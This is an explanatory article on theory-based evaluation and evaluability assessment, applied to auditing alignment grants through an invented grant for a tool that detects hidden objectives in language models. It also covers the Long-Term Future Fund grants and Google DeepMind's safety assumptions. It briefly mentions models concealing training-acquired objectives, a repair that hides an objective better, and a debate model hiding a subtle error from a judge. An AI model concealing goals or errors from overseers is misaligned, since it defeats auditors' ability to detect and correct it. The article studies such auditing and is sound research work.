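# Theory-Based Program Evaluation and Its Use in Auditing Alignment Grants and Research Agendas

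## What theory-based evaluation is and how it arose

Theory-based evaluation is a way of finding out whether and how a program caused its intended results. A program is any organized, funded effort to bring about a change, such as a job-training course, a national research fund or a single research grant. The evaluator writes down, step by step, how the program is supposed to work and checks each step against evidence. The approach developed in social policy and development aid, where evaluators often cannot find a comparable group of people outside the program.

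Theory-based evaluation arose from a common problem for funders, who see a result some time after giving money but do not know whether the money caused it, or how. Evaluators call the unexamined steps between the money and the result the "black box". In a randomized trial, the evaluator randomly assigns some people to the program and keeps others out, and the later difference between the two groups measures the program's average effect. The trial does not show how the program produced that effect. *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide for federal evaluators, criticizes such designs for leaving open whether a disappointing program rested on a wrong idea or was poorly delivered. In many settings, a trial is also impossible because of cost, ethics or timing.

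Carol Weiss's 1995 essay on American anti-poverty programs, *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, breaks job training for disadvantaged young people into fifteen small steps. Young people hear of the course, sign up and attend regularly; the trainers teach well; the trainees absorb the lessons and look for work; jobs exist in the trades they have learned; employers hire them; and they stay in those jobs. Any of these steps can fail. Weiss estimated that, in the best cases, such programs led to an employment rate perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher than among nonparticipants. Policy circles hailed a welfare-to-work program in San Diego as a great success when about 6 percent more of its participants than of its control group had jobs after two years, and some of that difference later faded. Even with a control group, nobody could tell from the San Diego figure which step had lost the most people.

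### The basic vocabulary

A *logic model* is a diagram of a program's sequence from inputs and activities to outputs, outcomes and impact. For job training, the inputs are money and trainers, and the activity is the course. An *output* is what the program itself produces, such as a young person who has finished the course. An *outcome* is what others do differently because of it, such as an employer hiring that person. The *impact* is the final change in the world, such as steady earnings, less crime and less welfare dependency. Usage varies between governments. Canadian federal evaluators speak of immediate, intermediate and ultimate outcomes, while the *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation for its departments, calls early and medium-term results outcomes and long-term results impact.

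A *theory of change* is a logic model plus the reasons why each step should lead to the next and the conditions this requires. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat likens it to the story of what happens in the arrows between the boxes of the diagram. A *link* is one such arrow, a step from a cause to its expected effect. For example, a trainee learns to arrive on time, so her employer keeps her on. A *causal assumption* is a condition that must hold for the link to work. The job-training program assumes that young people lack work mainly because they lack skills and work habits. If the real cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, even good training will not lead to hiring.

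Many evaluators also use the term *mechanism* for the process by which a cause produces its effect. In the European Commission's *Theory-Based Evaluation*, guidance for evaluators of regional development programs, mechanisms include the beliefs, desires and decisions that lead people to act as they do. An employer's growing trust in punctual trainees would be a mechanism, but the logic model contains only the training and the hiring.

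The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the program. Nobody can observe it directly, so a trial uses a control group to estimate it. Occasionally the counterfactual is obvious without a control group. For example, if a project supplies water to a village and households then spend less time fetching it, the evaluator needs no comparison village. UK government guidance, which takes this example from the development literature, limits this approach to cases where the evaluator is confident that nothing else would have changed.

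A claim of *attribution* is about how much of a change the program caused, while a claim of *contribution* is that the program was one of the causes that mattered. Suppose a government pays nurses an allowance to work in rural areas, and more of them move there. The allowance may have helped, but so may the job market for nurses, the particular places on offer and the nurses' own backgrounds. In such a case, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises evaluators to ask whether and how the allowance made a noticeable contribution, rather than search for a single cause.

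The evaluator sets out the theory of change together with rival explanations for the result, gathers evidence on both, opens the account to critics and the people involved, and revises the theory based on what they find. The rival explanations deserve as much care as the theory. *Theory-Based Designs*, the Evaluation Task Force's training material for British civil servants, uses the civil servants' own evaluation course as a worked example. If departments carry out more and better evaluations after the course, the course may be the reason. But senior officials may have begun to ask for evaluations, new spending rules may have made them compulsory, or departments may have hired analysts who already had the skills. An evaluator who interviewed only satisfied trainees would miss these other explanations.

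The Evaluation Task Force imagines a school attendance program that seems to succeed in Bristol and fails in Middlesbrough. A theory-based evaluation can address whether the program contributed to the improvement in Bristol, how it did so, why Middlesbrough was different, and what the program would need to work in a third city. It cannot measure the size of the improvement precisely. A funder who mainly wants that figure, and who can form a control group, would do better to run an experiment.

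### How the approach arose

According to Becky Carter's literature review for Britain's aid ministry, *Theory-based evaluation approach* (2012), experiments with little theory behind them were popular among evaluators from the late 1950s. Dissent began in the 1960s. Edward Suchman's *Evaluative Research* (1967) addressed the problem of proving that a program meant to change behavior does what it set out to do. In a 1971 text, he argued that the question "Does it work?" presupposes some reason for expecting the program to work. He thought evaluators should test whether a program changes the intermediate cause it targets, and leave other researchers to test whether that cause produces the final effect. For job training, evaluators would test whether trainees acquire good work habits and assume that those habits lead to jobs.

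Weiss went beyond that boundary. In a 1972 textbook, she urged evaluators to use a program's assumptions as the framework for the evaluation, as she later recalled in the Global Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going*. By 1995 she wanted evaluators to follow the assumptions to the end of the chain and show which ones broke down and where. This improves considerably on Suchman's version, because a program can teach excellent work habits and still not lead to employment if the town has no jobs.

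According to Huey Chen, Joseph Wholey insisted in works of 1979 and 1987 that a program is not ready for evaluation until somebody has worked out its theoretical basis. He thought an evaluation was less likely to be useful if the program's objectives were unclear or no testable assumptions connected its parts. Evaluators often associate the logic model with Wholey, though histories of the diagram trace it further back, to Suchman's book or to the 1950s.

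Chen and the sociologist Peter Rossi named the approach "theory-driven evaluation" in 1980, and Chen's 1990 book made it prominent. Weiss's essay popularized the phrase "theory of change". In 1997 two British researchers, Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, published the founding book of realist evaluation. They argued that a program offers people resources and reasons to choose differently, and that people's circumstances affect whether they do, so a program that works in one place may fail in another. Carter reports a comparison by the evaluation scholar Nicoletta Stame of what these writers thought the black box contained. Chen and Rossi saw it as empty, because programs had no theory and the evaluator had to supply one. Weiss saw it as full of theories, and the people involved had to agree on which were worth testing. Pawson and Tilley saw it as full of the people whose choices the program tries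 to change.

Contribution analysis originated in the office of Canada's Auditor General in the 1990s. Public managers had to account for results that they only partly controlled. In *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis*, John Mayne (2001) described steps they could take to give a credible account of what their program had contributed. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, Mayne (2019) noted that interest had grown, that evaluators were applying the approach in different ways and that several reviews had raised concerns about it.

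Evaluators never settled on a vocabulary for theory-based evaluation, and Carter found experts divided over whether it is a single, well-defined approach. Some saw little consensus on its name or central features, while others thought the basic idea was entirely consistent across the various labels. A recurring condition in her review is that evaluators must use the theory to guide the evaluation, not just write it out. Use of the approach also lagged behind advocacy for it. Weiss thought it premature to make grandiose promises when evaluators had completed only a few large studies of this kind, and seventeen years later Carter cited a review that still found few studies applying the approach in practice.

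Evaluators now have several methods for testing a theory of change. Contribution analysis assesses whether a program helped cause an observed outcome. Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by judging how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Realist evaluation examines for whom a program works, in what circumstances and why. Evaluators use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to look for combinations of conditions that successful cases share, and it works best with 10 to 50 cases. All four methods can be used without a comparison group, but how well they support causal claims without one is disputed.

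### An invented alignment grant

An *alignment grant* is money for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and a *research agenda* is a sustained line of such research with a shared aim and method. The running example from here on is an invented grant in which a funder pays a research group $600,000 over two years to build a tool that helps auditors find hidden objectives in language models, the AI systems that generate text. A hidden objective is an aim that a model picked up in training and that its developer neither intended nor noticed. The auditors examine a model for such faults before its release.

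The theory of change has six links. The causal assumptions in the table are examples, and each link needs others as well.

| Link | Expected effect | Level | One causal assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool works on test models with planted objectives | Output | Researchers can plant an objective firmly enough to make the test a fair one |
| 2 | The tool works on frontier models, the most capable of their day | Output | Objectives that arise by accident resemble the planted ones |
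| 3 | A developer's audit team adopts the tool | Outcome | The team has the access and the time to run it |
| 4 | The tool finds problems that other methods miss | Outcome | Such problems exist, and existing methods overlook them |
| 5 | The developer acts on the problems before release | Outcome | The findings reach someone with the authority to delay a release |
| 6 | The released model does less harm | Impact | The repair removes the objective instead of hiding it better |

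The researchers control link 1 almost entirely, since they build both the tool and the test models and know the right answers in advance. Their final report to the funder will probably focus on this link. From link 3 onwards, the result depends on people the grant does not pay. A tool that performs very well on test models may go unused because it takes three weeks to run and the developer allows one week for the audit.

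Even if the developer postpones a release after the tool exposes a fault, it is uncertain what would have happened without the tool. The developer's own staff might have found the same fault a few days later, or another research group might have published a similar tool in the same year. The funder could hardly attribute the whole postponement to its $600,000. It could claim a contribution if the audit team's records showed that the tool's finding was among the reasons for the decision and that the other methods in use had not found the fault.

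### Why alignment funding invites the approach

The UK government considers experimental and quasi-experimental designs most practical when an intervention is distinct and stable, has a large effect within a short time, and reaches enough participants for the evaluator to form a comparison group. It recommends theory-based methods when, for example, no suitable counterfactual is available or the intervention acts on a complex system. The government wrote these conditions for public policy, not AI research, but nearly all of them favor theory-based methods for the invented grant.

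To run a trial on link 5, the funder would need dozens of frontier developers and would have to give the tool to half of them, chosen at random. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they differ in size, staff and procedure. They also read one another's publications, so a company without the tool might copy its main idea within months.

The chain is also long. Between the first grant payment and the release of an audited model, the developer may adopt other safeguards, a government may pass a law, and the frontier models will differ from those the researchers had in mind. Even a clear improvement at the end would have many possible causes. The evaluator can look for evidence on the earlier links while the work is still in progress. The Evaluation Task Force gives a comparable case from research spending. Evaluators of the British contributions to the European Space Agency built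 their framework on a theory of change because the timescales were long and there was no counterfactual.

The final outcome is harder to measure because the most important harm is a catastrophe, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen. A quiet decade would look the same to a funder whether the tool had prevented a disaster or no disaster had ever been on the way. A control group would not help much. If the event is rare enough, it will occur in neither group, and the trial will show no difference even if the tool is very valuable. By contrast, an evaluator can measure the benefit of the village's new water supply with a watch.

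The impracticality of experiments is a reason to look for another method, but it isn't evidence that a theory-based evaluation of the grant would give correct answers. Contribution analysis, for example, starts from an observed outcome, and the evaluator may never have one for link 6. The evaluator can observe links 1 to 5, at least in principle, and can test some of them with experiments. For instance, one audit team could examine a set of models with the tool while another examines the same models without it, and the difference in their results would bear directly on link 4. For link 6, the evaluator has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the record of lesser harms after release or tests of whether the repaired model still pursues the objective.

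## Deciding whether a program can be evaluated yet

An *evaluability assessment* is a short study, done before an evaluation, of whether evaluating a program would give reliable answers that somebody would use. It does not judge the program's results. Joseph Wholey developed the method in the 1970s, when American federal agencies were buying many evaluations and learning little from them. Trevisan and Huang (2003), in *Evaluability Assessment*, attribute much of this problem to the programs themselves. Federal programs on poverty, housing and health often lacked the measurable goals and connecting logic that Wholey considered necessary, and evaluators sometimes could not tell which official was responsible. Some programs barely existed except on paper, so an evaluator could only find that they had no effect.

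Wholey's remedy was to send evaluators first to the people who would use the results. The evaluators asked what these people expected of the program and compared the intended program with what its staff actually did. They then gave the managers agreed objectives and a list of options, which could include changes to the program as well as evaluation designs. Federal agencies used the method widely until the early 1980s and sparingly after that, perhaps because Wholey and other advocates had left government. Aid agencies later adopted it. Rick Davies's *Planning Evaluability Assessments* (2013), a synthesis for Britain's aid ministry, DFID, draws on 133 documents about it. CGIAR, an international network for agricultural research, issued its own guidelines in IAES's *Conducting and Using Evaluability Assessments within CGIAR* (2022).

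### The three questions

Davies compared the guidance of eight international agencies and found that it mostly covered three questions: whether the program's theory is clear and plausible, whether the necessary evidence exists or someone could still collect it, and whether anyone will use the evaluation's findings.

To judge the theory, the assessor checks whether the program's documents describe an unbroken causal chain from its activities to its intended impact. If they don't, the assessor has to reconstruct one. The chain should be plausible within the program's lifetime, and the people involved should broadly agree on it. Trevisan and Huang describe an assessment of the Georgia Research Alliance, through which six American universities recruited prominent scientists, hoping to help the state's economy. The universities wanted the alliance to increase research, while businesses wanted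 products they could sell. Counting publications would have measured progress only toward the universities' goal.

A theory can be clear and plausible and still be wrong. Davies therefore distinguishes a good theory from an evaluable one. The assessor only needs to know whether an evaluation could find the theory's errors.

The question about evidence covers existing records and those that staff could still collect. Davies's checklist includes measurements from before the program began, lists of who took part in which activities, and the raw data behind earlier reviews. Early measurements are urgent because nobody can take them later. Timing also matters, because partnerships in Georgia took seven to fifteen years to produce significant results, and economic cycles affected those results. The assessors proposed periodic assessments for the managers and a comprehensive evaluation for policymakers.

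To find out whether anyone will use an evaluation's results, the assessor asks the likely users what decision they face, when they will make it and how they would respond to bad news. Public Health Ontario's *Focus on evaluability assessment* treats a program as not ready for an outcome evaluation unless the intended users will use the results. A program can fail this condition even when a funder commissions the study, because the funder may have already decided to renew the program.

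Davies also reports an analysis of 28 democracy and human rights projects that Sweden's aid agency funded. Assessors had scored the projects on 13 criteria, but two were enough to pick out 86 percent of the most evaluable ones: whether the project had identifiable outputs, and how easily an evaluator could credit the benefits to that project alone. Alignment grants usually meet the first criterion, since they produce papers and software, but not the second.

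### Steps and verdicts

Most versions of the assessment share the same core steps, though Davies could not recommend a single sequence. The assessor agrees on the boundaries of the program, collects and reviews the documents, talks to the people involved, writes recommendations and discusses them with those people. The order varies because interviews often turn up more documents. A desk review takes about five days, and an assessment in the program's own country takes up to two weeks. DFID's desk reviews cost £4,000 on average. Davies argues that an assessment costing a tenth as much as the evaluation pays for itself if it makes the evaluation a tenth more valuable. This is true only if the evaluation was already worth its cost, and Wholey's experience gives some reason to doubt that.

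Davies prefers an independent assessor. A firm that hopes to win the evaluation contract has an incentive to play down the difficulties, while a manager who fears the evaluation has an incentive to exaggerate them.

Some agencies turn the answers into a score and set a pass mark. A template from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, for example, requires average scores above 50 percent before an evaluation can go ahead. Davies advises against pass marks without very good grounds, because a program unsuited to one kind of evaluation may be suited to another. He would use the score to indicate how difficult an evaluation would be, and managers and evaluators would then have to address the difficulties.

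In practice, an assessor can reach one of four verdicts:

- **Evaluate now.** The theory is clear, the data exist and somebody has a decision to make. Alberta Health Services' *An overview of evaluability assessment* considers a program ready when the assessor finds no major gaps.
- **Evaluate only the early links.** The later effects are still years away, but the program has already produced something that an evaluator can examine.
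- **Repair the theory or the records first.** The people involved disagree about the program's purpose, for example, or nobody has kept the necessary data.
- **Do not evaluate.** No feasible study would give a reliable answer or affect a decision.

The last verdict is hard to deliver when the assessor expects to be paid for the evaluation. Davies found one company that delivered it in 2006, for an American aid program for small businesses in Brazil. The company lost little money by being honest because it had a larger contract covering several projects.

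### A research fund that prepared before it judged

The Global Challenges Research Fund (GCRF) was a £1.5 billion British government fund for research on the problems of developing countries. Bodies including research councils, national academies and the UK Space Agency distributed the money. The responsible ministry split the evaluation into a Foundation Stage and a main evaluation that it planned to commission in 2019. Barr, Bryan and colleagues reported in *GCRF Evaluation Foundation Stage* (November 2018) that the Foundation Stage served the same purpose as an evaluability assessment, but on a much larger scale.

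The evaluators first worked out a theory of change with officials and the distributing bodies. They drew it on one page and wrote a narrative explaining each causal step and its assumptions, including assumptions about how research comes to be used. They separated the results that the fund could influence directly from those it could influence only indirectly. The theory covered 15 years, according to Itad, one of the two firms that did the work.

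They then studied the fund's processes from late 2015 to June 2018. They examined how the distributing bodies framed their calls for proposals, how panels chose among the applications, who succeeded and what monitoring data the fund collected. They also surveyed grant holders, panel members and unsuccessful applicants. They then designed a five-year evaluation, with separate modules on topics such as management, research quality, gender and impact, for users ranging from ministers and Parliament to research partners in developing countries. They did not judge whether the research had improved poor people's lives, which would have been premature under a theory that spanned 15 years.

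The evaluators finished their theory when the fund was almost three years old, too late to guide the first calls for proposals. The Foundation Stage also went further than Davies recommends. He thinks an independent assessor should examine which designs are feasible but leave the choice to the team that will carry out the evaluation. A detailed strategy may tie later evaluators to a design they would not have chosen.

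### What an outsider could learn about 23 grants

An early review of AI safety grants shows how much an evaluation depends on the available records. The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on AI safety and other issues that could affect humanity's long-term future. Nuño Sempere's 2021 review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, covered 23 of its grants, worth $803,650, from two rounds in 2018 and 2019. He left out five more, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Sempere worked largely alone, searching Google and two online forums for public information about each grantee.

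| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or exceeded expectations. Sempere could find very little about six others, which had received 36 percent of the money. If all six succeeded, the share would be 74 percent. Sempere was at first inclined to treat the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

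Good records would not have solved the whole problem, because an evaluator can have data on a grant's output and still be unable to evaluate its outcome. Robert Miles received a $39,000 grant to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which was uncertain and difficult to measure.

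Sempere published two of his assessments as examples and showed the full set only to some of the fund's members. He thought that most grantees had taken reasonable risks, that a bad public review could hurt them, and that a mistaken one could do disproportionate harm. These are good reasons, but readers can't check the other 21 ratings. A funder could avoid much of this problem by telling applicants, before they accept the money, what it will later publish about them. The review also covers a small, early portfolio, and the fund had already changed considerably by 2021.

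### The dispute over written criteria

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that ran out of money in 2025 after several AI safety funders turned it down. That June, he accused these funders of having no formal written criteria for choosing among applications for AI governance work, which concerns the laws and institutions that control AI. He also argued that much of the research they supported had no clear theory of change, because nobody had explained who was supposed to read the papers, why those readers would then act differently, or how this would make a catastrophe less likely.

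Green-Lowe had refereed applications for homelessness grants in about 30 American counties. Independent judges scored each application on a published rubric, which gave, for example, up to eight points for providing as many apartments as promised. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar but remain free to overrule the scores if they wrote down their reasons.

He had an obvious interest in the matter, but the rejection letters he published support part of his complaint, since they contain no scores or benchmarks. The charge that funders had no criteria needs qualifying, as he partly acknowledged. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had published a list that included the applicant's theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness, though it weighed these "holistically". At the Long-Term Future Fund, an investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, and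 the average score had to pass a threshold. Applicants could not find out how the funders weighed one consideration against another, or what would earn a high score.

Some grantmakers defended their methods when Green-Lowe questioned them. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said his fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, but later decided such estimates were too hard to get right. A third feared that applicants would game explicit targets. For example, if a funder counted meetings with Congress, an advocacy group could arrange hundreds of useless ones.

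Public agencies and large foundations use formal criteria, which answers the doubt about whether functional funds do. Gaming is a more serious concern, especially for research. A homeless person who moves into an apartment has already gained much of what the program was for, but a published paper is many steps away from a safer AI system. A rubric that rewarded papers would encourage researchers to stop at publication. A written theory of change carries less of this risk because it includes the later steps, even when nobody can score them yet.

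*Hits-based giving* further complicates the use of scores. A hits-based funder backs many risky projects, expecting most to fail and hoping that a few successes will be large enough to justify the rest. Sempere found his results intuitively disappointing but allowed that the fund might have been taking the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was the opposite, that so many successes meant the fund was being too cautious. Sempere's table cannot show which view is right, because a grant that slightly exceeded expectations would appear in the same row as one that transformed its field. A hits-based funder should still write down a theory, because if only one grant in twenty is going to matter, the funder should know in advance what success would look like.

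A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund has since agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluations. The fund had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results. The manager also offered to compare an outside critic's list of disappointing grants with the fund's internal progress reports. If those reports are reasonably complete, the fund could evaluate grants that an outsider like Sempere could find almost nothing about.

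### The invented grant at month 12

Suppose the invented grant for an auditing tool has reached month 12, and the funder will decide at month 18 whether to renew it. The researchers have tried the tool on eight test models with planted objectives, and it found the objective in five. They have not yet tried it on a frontier model. Someone on a developer's audit team has expressed interest, but the team has promised nothing. An assessor spends five days reading the documents and interviewing the researchers, the funder and the audit team.

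| Link | Is the theory clear and plausible? | Is there evidence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Works on test models | Yes | Yes, from eight trials | Evaluate now |
| 2. Works on frontier models | Clear, but its plausibility is uncertain | Not without access to a frontier model | Arrange access first |
| 3. Audit team adopts it | No, the proposal just assumes adoption | Only one expression of interest | Repair the theory |
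| 4. Finds problems other methods miss | Yes | Not yet, but early records are possible | Start the records |
| 5–6. Developer acts; less harm follows | Only in outline | None for some time | Do not evaluate yet |

The funder would be unlikely to renew the grant if the tool failed on test models, so it would use an evaluation of link 1. The eight existing trials are weak evidence, since the researchers knew the answers and may have adjusted the tool to fit them. An outsider could plant objectives in ten new models and withhold the answers until the researchers had submitted theirs. This test would take weeks and finish before the renewal decision.

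The interviews also show a disagreement like the one in Georgia. The researchers would be content with a well-received paper, while the funder wants auditors to use the tool. To repair link 3, the assessor asks the audit team what would stop it from using the tool. If the team can't use a tool that takes more than a week to run, the researchers still have a year to make theirs faster. The assessor also asks the team to start recording which faults it finds, how it finds them and how long that takes. Without those records, nobody can later tell whether the tool found anything the team would have missed.

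### When assessment becomes delay

Evaluability assessment can also become a way to postpone judgment. Debra Rog's review of the early American assessments found that few led to an evaluation. This is not necessarily a failure, since some of the evaluations not done would have been useless. The record of the Inter-American Development Bank is more worrying. Despite repeated assessments, the project designs it approved in 2009 scored worse than those of 2001 on eight of nine dimensions. The bank had doubled its number of projects in that time, so the scores might have been even lower without the assessments. But a later review found no sign that project teams had filled the gaps in the designs after approval, as intended.

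Alignment funders are especially prone to this danger because the final link is never ready to evaluate. A grantee can truthfully say every year that it is too early to know whether the work has prevented a catastrophe. The funder still has to decide whether to renew the grant, and each renewal is a judgment of the work, however much or little evidence supports it. A verdict of "repair first" should therefore specify what is missing, who will supply it, by what date, and what the funder will do otherwise. For the invented grant, the funder could announce at month 12 that if no audit team has stated its requirements by month 18, the renewal decision will assume that nobody will adopt the tool.

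## Writing down the theory a program actually runs on

Evaluators often have to reconstruct a theory of change that nobody wrote down. The proposal for the hypothetical auditing tool explains how the tool will find hidden objectives but assumes that auditors will adopt it. The researchers presumably have some idea why auditors would, and the evaluator has to learn what it is before testing it. The European Commission warns that a badly reconstructed theory sometimes leads officials to end a program that could have worked.

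### Three ways to recover a theory

In 2003 the Dutch evaluation scholar Frans Leeuw described three ways to write down the theory a program runs on. The evaluator can work from documents and interviews, from a structured debate, or from the mental models of the people who run the program.

Leeuw called the work with documents and interviews the *policy-scientific approach*. The evaluator takes these steps:

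1. Collect statements about why the program is needed and why it should work. Phrases such as "the only way to solve this problem is" often introduce them.
2. Connect each statement to one of the program's goals.
3. Rewrite the statements as "if–then" propositions.
4. Look for the unstated reasons that connect one proposition to the next. Philosophers call such a reason a *warrant*.
5. Rewrite the warrants as propositions too, and draw a diagram of the whole.
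6. Check whether the propositions are consistent with one another and with existing research.

A warrant can be so familiar that nobody thinks to mention it. If someone predicts a bad year for an organization because its last five were bad, they are assuming that past performance predicts future performance.

Ehren, Leeuw and Scheerens (2005), in *On the Impact of the Dutch Educational Supervision Act*, applied this approach to a law on school inspections. One official statement read, "Compliance control will focus on ensuring a certain level of quality." They rewrote it as the proposition that if inspectors check that schools comply with the law, schools will eventually reach a satisfactory level of quality. Other propositions combined statements from different documents. The finished theory had weaknesses that were hard to see in the original texts. The law relied partly on parents reading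 the published inspection reports and choosing better schools, but earlier research had found that only 2 percent of parents chose a school by its pupils' results. The law also encouraged schools to develop their own quality standards, yet it promised lighter inspection only to schools that measured what the inspectors measured.

In Leeuw's *strategic assessment approach*, people with a stake in the program debate its assumptions. The organizer groups people who largely agree, so that most of the disagreement is between groups. Each group lists the people on whom its preferred strategy depends and what it assumes about them. It then rates each assumption by how much the strategy depends on it and how certain the group is that it is true. When the groups meet, each makes its best case for its strategy while the others may only ask for information. The groups then hold an open debate about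 the assumptions they rated differently. Finally, they try to agree on a common strategy. If they fail, they record the disagreement and discuss what research might settle it.

*Eliciting and reconstructing programme theory* describes a half-day workshop modeled on these stages. A regional health office in Britain was asking local organizations to pledge changes that would reduce obesity. Its staff individually listed the program's goals, then placed its activities on a diagram of concentric circles according to how much control they had over each. They debated what kind of action each activity was, and finally drew arrows from activities to outcomes. The circles gave them a better idea of what they could realistically achieve. However, the evaluators invited only the health office's staff, so the organizations that had to make the changes were not there to explain why they would keep their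 pledges. A workshop on the auditing tool would have the same gap if the funder and the researchers held it without auditors.

In Leeuw's *elicitation approach*, the evaluator looks for mental models, the beliefs people hold about how their organization and its surroundings work. Some of these beliefs are so habitual that people no longer notice them. The evaluator reads the documents that direct the staff's work, watches managers make decisions, and works alongside them when a plan breaks down. In interviews, the evaluator avoids official language, asks people to take unusual roles, and listens for contradictions. For the invented grant, the evaluator might ask a researcher to play an auditor with one free week and explain why she would spend it on this tool. The evaluator then discusses the results with each person and with the team, and compares their beliefs with research on organizations.

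### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

In 1974, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals and organizations learn, drew a distinction that explains why interviews alone are not enough. An *espoused theory* is the account people give of what they do and why, while a *theory-in-use* consists of the assumptions that govern their behavior. ALARA's *Resource papers in action research* reports that, in their view, people are often unaware that their two theories differ. A gap between them is therefore not evidence of lying. According to *Chris Argyris*, an online introduction to his work, they compared a theory-in-use to the grammar of everyday speech, which most people follow without being able to state its rules.

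Decisions about spending, hiring and stopping work are good evidence of a theory-in-use because each one requires the program to give something up. Suppose the researchers say they are building their tool for auditors. Of their $600,000 budget, $585,000 is for salaries and computing and $15,000 is for working with auditors. They have hired two people with strong publication records and nobody who has built software for outside users. In month 9, when computing time ran short, they stopped work on a faster version of the tool and kept the experiments for a conference paper. These decisions fit a theory that isn't in the proposal, which is that auditors will adopt the tool without further help if the researchers publish a convincing paper.

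Some of these decisions have other explanations. Talking to auditors is cheap, so $15,000 may be plenty, and perhaps no suitable engineer applied. The decision in month 9 is better evidence, because a group that believed adoption depended on speed would have had a strong reason to keep working on the faster version. The evaluator should still ask about it, since the conference may have had a deadline while the faster version had none.

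The funder has a theory-in-use too. If it has always renewed grants that led to papers and never asked whether anyone used the results, its grantees can reasonably conclude that it wants papers. Abandoned work is harder to trace than spending, because grantees seldom report it. The evaluator can compare the proposal with later progress reports and ask what happened to any planned work the reports no longer mention.

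### A template for each link

Once the evaluator has gathered statements and decisions, four questions turn each arrow in the diagram into a claim that evidence could contradict. Link 3 of the invented grant, adoption by an audit team, might look like this:

| Question | Answer for link 3 |
|---|---|
| Who must do what? | The head of a developer's audit team must assign someone to run the tool on a model before its release |
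| Why would they? | They expect the tool to find hidden objectives that their present methods miss, at a cost they can accept |
| What must hold? | The tool runs within the week available for the audit; the developer permits outside software on an unreleased model; somebody repairs the tool when it breaks |
| What would show that the link failed? | By month 24, no team has used the tool in an audit before a release, although at least one team had a working copy and a model to audit |

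The proposal said "adoption" without identifying the person who had to decide. Once the template names her, the evaluator can ask her about the decision. The evaluator should also write the template's last answer before the results arrive. Otherwise the researchers could later count 400 downloads as adoption, even if no auditor had run the tool on an unreleased model. The template doesn't include the probability that the link will hold, which needs a separate estimate.

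The evaluator should record where each answer came from. In this example, the one-week limit came from the audit team, and the need for repairs is the evaluator's guess. The motive in the second row is also a guess until someone on the audit team confirms it.

### What Google DeepMind wrote down

Few alignment documents state their assumptions as fully as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan rests on five assumptions about how such AI will develop.

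| Assumption | Main evidence offered | Consequence for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues: developers keep improving AI through more computing power, more data and better learning algorithms | This approach has a strong record, could keep growing until 2030 and has no mature rival | Fit safety measures to present methods of building AI |
| There is no human ceiling on AI's abilities | AI already surpasses people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures, and nobody has offered a principled reason why progress would stop at the human level | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
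| Timelines are uncertain and may be short | Forecasts vary widely, and forecasters have a poor record | Prefer measures that developers could apply at any time |
| AI research may speed itself up | Some economic models, estimates of the returns to software research, and surveys of AI researchers allow for it | Use AI to speed up safety research as well |
| Progress is approximately continuous: steady increases in computing and research do not cause huge jumps in general ability | Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and scores on broad tests have not jumped suddenly | Test safety measures as abilities grow, and leave the most distant risks for later |

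Shah and colleagues name two ways their first assumption could prove false. Progress under the current paradigm might slow drastically before AI becomes dangerous, which would make much of their research less important, but the danger would also be smaller. Or a different paradigm might replace the current one, which would force them to rethink their plan fundamentally. The document's summary lists only four assumptions and mentions the current paradigm just in passing, so an evaluator who relied on it could miss the assumption with the most serious consequences.

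Shah and colleagues also describe what would count against continuity. Their plan can tolerate sudden improvements if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model that went from total failure to reliable success in many fields at once would contradict the assumption. They don't specify how often is too often, so an evaluator would have to agree on a number with them in advance.

The evidence is stronger for some assumptions than for others. The argument that research could accelerate depends partly on a ratio, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. If AI did all the research, progress would keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of computers as long as *r* was above 1. For chess programs, which have the best data, researchers estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several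 other fields the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues therefore call acceleration plausible, and an evaluator who wrote that they expect it would misstate their theory.

Some of the reasoning needs rechecking as AI improves. Shah and colleagues set aside the risk that a model's goals might drift as it learns on the job, partly because AI was still much worse than people at picking up new skills. As a test of this ability, they cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. AI scores on the first version have risen greatly since then. One benchmark doesn't settle the matter, but an evaluator should ask whether Google DeepMind would still set the risk aside.

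The five assumptions are about the future of AI and do not explain how any particular piece of research will reduce harm, so the evaluator has to recover those links from the rest of the document. One of the document's main ideas is *amplified oversight*, in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI. In one version, two copies of a model try to point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The corresponding proposition is that if one copy hides a subtle error, the other will explain it and the judge will penalize the first. The warrant, which an experiment could test directly, is that once someone explains an error, a person can recognize it even if she would have missed it on her own.

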